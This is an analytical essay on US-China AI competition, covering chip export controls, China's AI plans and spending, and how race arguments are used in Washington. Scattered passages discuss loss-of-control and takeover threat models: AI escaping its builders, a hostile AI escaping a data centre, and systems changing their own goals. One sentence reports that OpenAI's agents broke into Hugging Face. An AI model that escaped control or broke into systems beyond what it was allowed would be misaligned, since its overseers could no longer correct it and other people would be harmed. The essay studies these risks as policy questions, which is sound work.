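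A limit on the use of AI to improve AI would more directly address what makes the race dangerous, since an intelligence explosion depends on AI improving AI. Banks and manufacturers could still use the models they have. Suppose a treaty allowed AI to do no more than half of a developer's research. The parties would have to decide whether this meant half the hours, half the tasks or half the results, and whether a program that only corrects a researcher's code counts. A foreign inspector would need to see logs, code and unpublished experiments, which are the secrets a company most wants to keep from its commercial rivals. A country that accepted such inspections to restrain the race to transformative AI could therefore lose its lead in conventional rivalry.

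### Paying for adoption

Governments could also skip frontier training and spend their money on adoption. If Ding is right about diffusion, a country that did this might lose little economically. Alexander, relying mostly on conversations, describes a Chinese strategy of this kind. In his account, China accepts models one to two years behind America's, puts them into robots, drones and factories, and hopes to win there.

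Some of the money spent on adoption would still fund the race, because a subsidy for AI subscriptions becomes income for the company training the next frontier model unless the government restricts it to older or open models. Such a restriction would be fairly easy to check, since a model's age and licence are public. But even if a government favoured adoption, private companies could still race with their own money, and productivity gains from adoption would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

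### Chip export controls

American export controls on chips show how difficult it is to confine a policy to one contest. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send chips above certain performance levels to certain countries. The rules also cover many chips from foreign factories that use American technology. This coverage is essential because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

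In October 2022 the bureau restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Its stated reasons were weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections between them, which put them just inside the limits. In 2023 the bureau replaced its connection-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through a third country, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies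 data to AI chips fast enough to keep them running, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced licences worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned that training models for companies based in China could be a sign of work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

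The administration then loosened the controls on chips themselves. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and later permitted them. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Officials had normally refused licences for such chips, but in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. It limited each product's sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States, and required checks on who would use the chips remotely. The cap was generous enough that if Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send China enough for five data centres like the one above.

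Under the controls, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but apparently they could lawfully rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It took effect three days later and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". A chip's score is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores roughly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s.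 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, presumably based on a newer model.

Connected data centres count as one, so owners cannot avoid the limit by spreading work across several of them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that owners also need a licence if they start renting chips to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Those who already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get one. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also necessary if someone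 else uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese-owned companies. A supplier in California may therefore need to know what a tenant's customer in Malaysia is doing with a model, and shell companies could make that very hard to discover.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its control, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the bureau has the power to impose everything in the rule.

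### Three defences of the same rule

One defence of the controls is economic, since a Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips will find it harder to sell AI services. Officials rarely give this as the reason, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as part of a struggle that is both economic and military. However, the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, which would make little sense if the aim were to hold back Chinese online retailers and video platforms. The exemption does not cover systems that generate anything new. A retailer can rent unlimited chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, provided the data centre does nothing else for Chinese companies and the supplier reports the arrangement. If the same system also wrote descriptions of the shoes, the limit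 would apply.

The military argument for restricting every company based in China, rather than only arms makers, is that an army can use a civilian company's models. But 750 chips are enough for a good deal of intelligence analysis, and armed forces often use old models. The rule would therefore do more to slow the development of China's next military AI than to take away what its armed forces already have.

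Someone worried about transformative AI would point to the stated purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is to make it harder for these companies to train "advanced SI models". At the efficiency assumed above, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. If frontier training were the only concern, the limit could have been ten times higher and such a run would still take about a year. A low limit does make it harder to combine many small rentals into a large project, and researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the final run. But a low limit also applies to many businesses that have no interest in superintelligence.

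This defence fits badly with the H200 licences. Frontier training depends on total computing power, and a developer can make up for older chips by using more of them. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion. Trump distinguishes between the most advanced chips and the rest. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said on the day of the November rule, as CBS News reported. That view is reasonable for a country that wants both export income and a lead in ordinary technology, but it would be reckless if computing power could give a country world domination.

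The administration may not have had a single strategy in mind.

China's foreign ministry also accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" with the rule. To Beijing, a measure to slow a dangerous race looks the same as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry, because Chinese companies lose the same chips either way. To convince its rival that it was acting for safety, a government would probably have to accept a similar limit on its own companies.

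The rule also abolished the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That control was the only part of the export rules that singled out models by the scale of their training. The remaining controls depend on the number of chips and the customer's nationality, neither of which shows what the chips are for.

### Sorting other policies

Some policies are easier to assign to one contest, though few affect only one.

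| Policy | Conventional AI rivalry | Race to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faster energy permits | Cheaper power for all uses of AI | Larger training runs, sooner |
| Adoption subsidies | Higher productivity, the main effect | More income for frontier developers |
| Skilled visas | More engineers for every industry | More researchers for frontier companies |
| Safety testing of frontier models | Small extra cost | Slight delay, and a better chance of finding dangers |
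| Limits on automated AI research | Slower improvement of future products | Much slower progress, if inspectors can enforce them |
| Chip export controls | Fewer chips for the rival's industry and army | Fewer chips for the rival's frontier training |

Energy permits are the hardest to confine to one contest, because a data centre needs electricity for everything it does. A government could attach conditions to a visa or a subsidy, but engineers change jobs, and companies can move their own money to whatever the subsidy does not cover.

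Safety testing costs less than opponents often suggest. Alexander estimates that the main American proposals would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a leading model, and later ones perhaps another 1 per cent. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could train one about 9.8 times as large after paying for both sets of proposals. He contrasts these with a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use in decisions discriminates. That law could slow adoption considerably while hardly affecting frontier training. A rule's effect on either contest therefore depends on whether it applies to AI developers or users.

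### Views that reject the distinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, believe only the ordinary rivalry is real. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue, much as Ding does, that AI will take decades to spread because people must reorganise their work around it. They think AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals would have plenty of time to adopt it too. They also expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, a government has no reason to limit ordinary AI out of fear that someone will win a race to transformative AI.

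Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker for AI companies than for the rest of the economy. A hospital may take years to change how it works, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a shortage of chips would slow that research too, and that even a brilliant model must eventually be used in a world that changes slowly. Whether this answer is enough depends on how much an AI could do without anyone else adopting it, for instance by hacking.

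Other people see a single continuous race, in which ordinary AI keeps improving until it is transformative and nobody ever decides to enter a separate contest. An early Anthropic pitch to investors claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. If that were true, today's commercial lead would already be a lead in the race to transformative AI. So far it has not come true. Several companies have models of similar strength, and Chinese developers remain within a year of them. Even if progress is gradual, a limit can still make sense, just as a doctor who raises a drug's dose gradually must stop before it becomes lethal, but nobody knows at what point AI would become that dangerous.

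*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the pitch among its evidence and traces the whole disagreement to what people expect AI to become. It sorts expert opinion into three groups. The "dominance doctrine" is that the first country with superintelligence will overpower all the others. The "extinction doctrine" is that progress will be equally fast but people will lose control of AI, and humanity will probably die out or permanently lose its power. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over many or even most human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance between states. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to this last group, though they expect AI to replace fewer workers than some of its members do.

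The three doctrines imply different relationships between the two contests. If AI will bring dominance, conventional rivalry is mostly preparation for the race, and chips, revenue and engineers are valuable because they help a country finish first. If AI will bring extinction, winning the race brings no benefit and stopping it is urgent, even if that does some harm to ordinary industry. If AI will only replace workers, there is no such race, and slowing frontier research wastes money. People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction disagree mainly about whether the builders could keep control of the AI, so evidence on that question could turn a supporter of racing into an opponent.

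Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge. Co-author Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the classification does not depend on accepting that group's view. A government that gives some credence to all three doctrines could look for policies that make sense under each, and protecting model weights from theft is a good candidate. As Astral Codex Ten points out, securing a data centre against spies also makes it harder for a hostile AI to escape. Selling H200s to China is much harder to defend under all three doctrines at once. The extra income is a benefit under the replacement doctrine, but the sale gives computing power to a rival in the race under the dominance doctrine and to another racer under the extinction doctrine.

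## Which contest the United States and China are in

Whether a government should sell chips to its rival, or slow down in the hope that the rival will too, depends partly on what the rival is trying to do. American advocates of racing usually assume that China is also racing to transformative AI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the race narrative with Cave in 2018, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reject this assumption. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They think the Chinese government wants AI mainly for economic development.

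### Signs of a race

High spending on AI cannot settle the question, because both contests are expensive. Five other signs separate them better.

| Sign | Conventional AI rivalry | Race to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Growth, exports, stronger armed forces | A capability to reach first, perhaps by a set date |
| State money | Spread over many industries | Concentrated on one or a few projects |
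| Compute | Many data centres of different sizes | A few very large clusters |
| Secrecy | Companies protect some work and publish the rest | Developers hide their methods and guard model weights closely |
| Tolerance of risk | Governments hold back products they think unsafe | Governments accept serious dangers to save time |

Clusters of chips are useful evidence of which contest the two countries are in, because the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, whereas a hospital using AI can send its questions to any data centre with room. Clusters are also hard to hide. Government statements are much weaker evidence, since a government seeking support for a budget might say it is in a race, and one trying to calm its rival might deny it.

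The signs may also point in different directions for a government and for its companies, so each needs a separate judgement.

### General AI in China's plans

The Chinese government set out its AI Plus initiative in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which gives instructions to ministries and provinces. In the Chinese text, the numerical targets are for the spread of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, which should reach 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 the country should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". None of these targets requires a model to reach a particular level of ability.

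Beijing still expects a lot from AI. In the document, the State Council writes of reshaping how people work and live and of a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. It lists science first among six areas and wants AI to speed up major discoveries. AI with these effects would count as transformative. But the State Council expects to achieve them by spreading AI through the economy over ten years, and it names no system that China must build before anyone else.

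China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which its legislature approved in March 2026, mentions general AI. A sentence in Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) encourages work on AI agents, robots and several other technologies, then calls for the country to "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The sentence gives no date or budget and puts nobody in charge, and the next sentence returns to models for particular industries. The draft plan referred to AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

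The plan is similarly cautious about compute. It tells officials to study the case for building very large computing clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群), which is weaker than an instruction to build them. By comparison, it promises 500,000 new mobile network base stations. A separate list of research topics includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", alongside work on brain diseases.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether it does mention AGI depends on the translation of 通用人工智能, which can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task without necessarily doing them as well as people. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant preferred the second meaning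 and traced the term back to Chinese AI plans of 2017. Another participant replied that a five-year plan carries more weight because it sets top priorities that usually affect officials' promotion.

Official usage supports both readings. Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the phrase in the draft as "artificial general intelligence" (*China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*, 2026). But CCID (2025), a state research institute, reported on the 通用人工智能 industry using market figures for large language models, the technology behind existing chatbots. An official can therefore use the term without holding any view on superintelligence.

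In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined the same ambiguity by staging a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The believer pointed out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had called for developing general AI in spring 2023. The sceptic replied that the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, had soon explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks. The industry ministry then offered funding for general AI, but the same round also covered the metaverse, and the projects it described were data centres with just 1,024 chips. Even with H200 chips, a data centre of that size would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

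Some readers find the new plan more ambitious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead in AI and other advanced fields. In the Chinese text, the sentence with that phrase lists chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It does not list AI models, though they depend on chips and software. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing its broad use, which is close to what Ding recommends.

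### What the Chinese state pays for

The state does support some research aimed explicitly at general AI. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to BIGAI's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), the institute has since created a national key laboratory with Peking University and begun a training programme with the education ministry's support. In 2024 it presented "Tongtong", an AI in the form of a little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent, and the Beijing city government mentioned Tongtong in its annual report. This official backing is real, but it falls far short of a Manhattan Project.

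Most of the large sums go to AI in general. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years. ChinaTalk's believer saw this as proof of commitment, especially since the bank's chairman had singled out computing centres as a priority. The sceptic replied that the $28 billion a year would have to cover chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as models, and that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research.

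China's priorities were still broad at the end of 2026. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a Bulgarian news report, describes an industry ministry briefing in early December. The ministry said it would concentrate on advanced chips and basic algorithms and encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Some of that research could lead to AGI by a different route from the American one. The ministry presented the research as part of the AI Plus initiative, alongside robots and factory software.

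### Beijing's attitude to risk

Xi has spoken about loss of control more directly than Trump has. China News Service's *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？* (2026) reports that he told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against losing control. He also objected to countries putting their own security above that of others, presumably with American chip controls in mind.

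Chinese regulators have sometimes delayed AI products. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public. This is good evidence that the government will give up some speed in ordinary rivalry to keep political control. It is weaker evidence about the race to transformative AI, because a company waiting for a licence can still train a more powerful model for its own use. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want widespread AI that they can monitor and steer. Such officials would not want a superintelligence that nobody could steer, but they might find one very attractive if they expected to control it.

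A more recent statement sounds less cautious. In early December 2026 Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not lead to restrictions on it. But he made an exception for systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. People who worry about loss of control have those systems in mind, so he may be closer to Xi than his main message suggests. Gao's remarks appear in SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post.

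Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously but regards a runaway superintelligence as an American problem, since the Americans are free to stop if they are afraid of what they are building. On this view, China is pursuing a different goal from the United States but still will not slow down to reassure Washington. That would make mutual restraint difficult to achieve.

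### Several races between Chinese companies

*China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that Chinese developers compete mainly in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Adoption includes giving models away and selling services around them. The physical race covers robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones with assistants that can operate other apps. The adoption and physical races are both part of conventional rivalry.

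Efficiency matters in both contests. One way to make a model more efficient is quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill 5,600 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits they would fill only 1,400, so the model could run on about a quarter as many chips. A hospital could then afford to use it, and a laboratory could run four times as many automated researchers on the same hardware.

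Some founders do talk about AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made AGI his company's ultimate goal. Wu reasons that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so an AI that could perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities would create the world's largest industry. His motive is the commercial one that Aguirre describes, and it involves no plan for Chinese supremacy. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

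These companies' openness is evidence against a race for a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone can download Kimi K3, including the US armed forces. A company that believed its next model would let China dominate the world would be unlikely to publish the one before it. However, a company that is behind gives away little by publishing, since its main rivals already have better models. If a Chinese developer takes the lead, its decision whether to publish will be more informative.

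ChinaTalk's sceptic relied heavily on the gap in spending. Alibaba had promised $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. That argument has weakened. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean column from November 2026, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has borrowed $29.6 billion to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. If that is an annual figure, it exceeds the $52.6 billion that Google spent in 2024. Alibaba is issuing HK$80 billion of new shares (about $10 billion) to pay for AI infrastructure, and Tencent's second-quarter capital spending rose 176 per cent from a year earlier.

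Demand could explain much of this. ByteDance's Doubao model handled 63 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion by June 2026. With use nearly tripling in six months, ByteDance would need more data centres whether or not it believed in AGI.

### What American companies are aiming for

American companies state the goal of the race more openly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automating AI research is the first step in Aschenbrenner's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House official David Edelman points out that some of the leading companies were founded to develop AGI, or to develop it safely.

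American companies are spending far more than their Chinese competitors. Early in 2026, Brookings put planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year, and it expected American spending on AI computing to pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. After the first quarter, Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies' plans had risen to about $725 billion. If ByteDance spent its full $70 billion in one year and Tencent kept up its second-quarter pace, they would together spend roughly $100 billion.

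Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, says the race to AGI between American laboratories is driving this spending. The race is probably only part of the explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and would be building data centres anyway. The size of the largest sites is stronger evidence of the race's influence. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the Colossus 2 data centre at about 946 megawatts, enough for several hundred thousand advanced chips. Companies build at this scale to train frontier models, although they can also use the chips to serve customers.

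The evidence on secrecy and risk is less clear. The leading American developers keep their best models' weights private, but they would do so for commercial reasons anyway. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, yet both it and OpenAI later stopped some of their riskier work. Amodei has proposed slowing down, but only within a limit, which is how someone in a race would reason. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead.

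### The American government

Trump's words are consistent with either contest. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he described "super intelligence" as the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. That is close to the definition of transformative AI, but he was praising AI in general and named no capability that America had to reach first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a difference between administrations. Joe Biden's chip controls were reportedly meant in part to secure a lead in AGI, whereas Trump's officials seemed more sceptical about AGI and more interested in keeping the world using American technology.

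The US government leaves frontier models to private companies. Even Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme the White House helped announce in 2025, is privately funded. The Pentagon's large request for autonomous warfare was not for building frontier models either. Officials help AI companies mainly by speeding up energy projects and limiting regulation, which helps in both contests. Edelman thinks officials in Washington mostly use the race to justify policies they have already chosen, and that the idea of a race has deeper roots in Chinese politics and economics. This complicates the usual view that America is obsessed with racing and China is not, though Edelman was speaking of competition in general rather than a race to AGI.

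Washington has a high tolerance for risk. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that America would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI". According to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*, in September he had rejected a slowdown, citing the need to stay ahead of China, and called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a myth. If he believes that, he is not knowingly accepting the danger to win a prize, although the result may be the same. He has also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies providing for audits and internal monitoring.

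Washington also agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China, and in November it abolished the export control on model weights. These decisions make little sense for a government that believes it is in a race to transformative AI. They fit a government engaged in conventional rivalry, though one that protects companies trying to build transformative AI.

### Could Beijing be racing quietly?

The argument that China is not racing relies partly on what Chinese leaders have not said. This is weak evidence, since the US government announced the purpose of the Manhattan Project only after dropping the first bomb. If an analyst begins with a 30 per cent estimate that Beijing is racing, the estimate should change only modestly. For example, if there is a 60 per cent chance that a racing government would say as little as Beijing has, and a 95 per cent chance that a non-racing government would, the analyst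 should lower the estimate to 21 per cent.

A shortage of chips can also look like a lack of interest in superintelligence. ChinaTalk's believer argued that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get them. The sceptic answered that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them among small, underused data centres. Both had a point. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, admits that computing power is still in short supply. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories are also short of people. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level. Companies short of chips and people might well concentrate on efficiency and cheap applications even if they would rather build superintelligence.

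Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence, because in that case it had a choice. Brookings reports that when Washington relaxed its controls, the Chinese government limited imports of the chip to protect its domestic chip industry. A government that expected the next two years to decide who dominated the world would surely have bought every H200 it could. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a racing government would have limited imports, and a 50 per cent chance that any other government would have. The estimated probability that China is racing then falls from 21 to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how one decision to give up something valuable can change the estimate more than years of official silence.

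A government that expected a race lasting 15 years might still limit imports, accepting slower progress now in order to have its own chips later. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. People who believe that could want AGI very much and still see no reason to hurry. The import limits are therefore strong evidence against a sprint, but only weak evidence against preparation for a longer race.

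China could also stay close to the frontier without declaring any goal, by letting others pay for failed experiments and then copying what works. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional commission that recommended an AGI programme in 2024, notes that several Chinese developers face accusations of large-scale distillation. It adds that China's leaders have pressed companies to use domestic chips but have not put similar pressure on their training methods. This strategy works well in conventional rivalry but would fare badly in a fast intelligence explosion, because a company can distil only a model it can query, and the leader might keep its best model for internal use. China would then have to steal the weights or fall behind.

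Events in 2026 may have changed minds in Beijing, since American models improved quickly and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The newest Chinese statements show more concern about control, and in Gao's case some impatience with that concern. Gao had already written in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and had called AI the strategic high ground in competition between great powers. ChinaTalk said its verdict would change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and also changed their tone, but this has not happened. ByteDance's spending is a step towards centralising resources, but it is one company serving its own customers.

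### How confident one can be

Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders believe in AI but not in a race to AGI. The evidence supports this more for the central government than for China's AI companies.

| | Best description in late 2026 | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American AI companies | In both contests | High | Dropping the goal of automated AI research |
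| US government | In conventional rivalry, while helping companies that race | Moderate | A large federal AGI project, or strict secrecy over weights |
| Chinese AI companies | Mostly in conventional rivalry, though some founders want AGI | Moderate | Spending far beyond customer demand, or an end to open releases |
| Chinese government | In conventional rivalry | Fairly high for now, low for the 2030s | Unlimited purchases of foreign chips, or very large clusters under central control |

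A secret Chinese project remains possible. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have taken about a tenth of the chips China added in 2024, and its electricity use would be hard to notice on the national grid. Its suppliers and researchers would be more likely to reveal it than its chip or electricity use, as Katzke and Futerman say of a secret American project. A secret project would also have fewer chips than American companies use openly, so it would be a poor way to win the race.

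Confidence about the 2030s is low because Beijing could change course quickly. It has influence over China's banks, power companies and largest technology firms, and it would have a strong motive to change course if its leaders came to believe an American company was about to automate AI research. The five-year plan already calls for officials to study very large computing clusters, so a decision to build them could be among the first visible signs of a change.

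## How the race argument has been used in Washington

American politicians and company heads have cited a race with China to justify their policies since at least 2018, often without asking whether China was racing too. Many of them warn that the winner will dominate permanently, as it might in a race to transformative AI. But they propose building more and regulating less, which helps a country in conventional AI rivalry, and they don't mention the possibility that everyone loses the race to transformative AI.

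### Borrowed stakes

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate everyone else permanently.
2. If American companies slow down, China will build it first.
3. Safety rules would slow American companies down.
4. The United States should therefore avoid safety rules.

The Cairo Review attributes something close to the first premise to many American policymakers and think tanks. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post from before the release of GPT-5, Scott Alexander accuses people who argue this way of wanting "to have it both ways". He says they answer warnings about losing control of AI by calling it just another technology, then answer requests for time to make it safe by saying the delay would lose the race.

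But if AI is just another technology, the first premise is false. Alexander gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. The first premise is true only if AI can do things that no earlier technology could, and those abilities would also make it dangerous to the country that built it.

Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber more than nuclear weapons, unless it starts to improve itself so fast that crossing a single threshold decides the outcome. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, but America's rivals answered the stealth bomber with planes that were only slightly worse. If AI did improve itself that fast, he thinks its builders would have no chance to correct a system before it became vastly more powerful.

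The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that losing control is a smaller danger than losing to China. In the earlier example of two racing states, the winner gets 10, the loser gets nothing, and each loses 20 in a catastrophe. With a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, each state's expected payoff is −1.25. Suppose a safety rule reduces America's chance of winning a race that ends safely from 50 to 45 per cent. America is still better off with the rule if the rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

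Suppose AI is an ordinary technology that will raise productivity by 1.2 per cent. A rule that delays the whole gain by a month costs about 0.1 per cent of one year's output. A useless rule does not justify that loss, but the country will recover from it.

Not everyone who talks about a race makes this mistake. Aschenbrenner accepts the enormous stakes and the danger, and wants a long lead partly so that America can use some of it to work on safety. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, avoids the mistake by rejecting the idea of imminent AGI, which he has called "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", so his case doesn't depend on there being a permanent winner. Alexander is also too relaxed about falling behind in ordinary technology, since China suffered badly from industrialising late. Someone can believe that AI is like electricity and still care which country leads,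 but they cannot also claim that a delay of a few months would be fatal.

### The argument in use, 2018 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), made an early version of the argument to the Senate in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he spoke of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Both this threat and his remedy, avoiding such restrictions, belong to conventional rivalry, and the remedy addresses the threat because privacy rules can slow down a product. The senators faced an ordinary legislative question, whether a larger market share was worth some loss of privacy.

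In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission invoked the race to transformative AI when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. A crash programme is a natural remedy if the first country with AGI will dominate the rest, so the commission did not confuse this race with ordinary rivalry. But the word "acquiring" suggests that AGI would be like a bomb, which does nothing until its owner uses it. If AGI might escape its owner's control, the programme could cause the disaster that makes the race dangerous. The recommendation also went further than most of Washington did at the time. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China.

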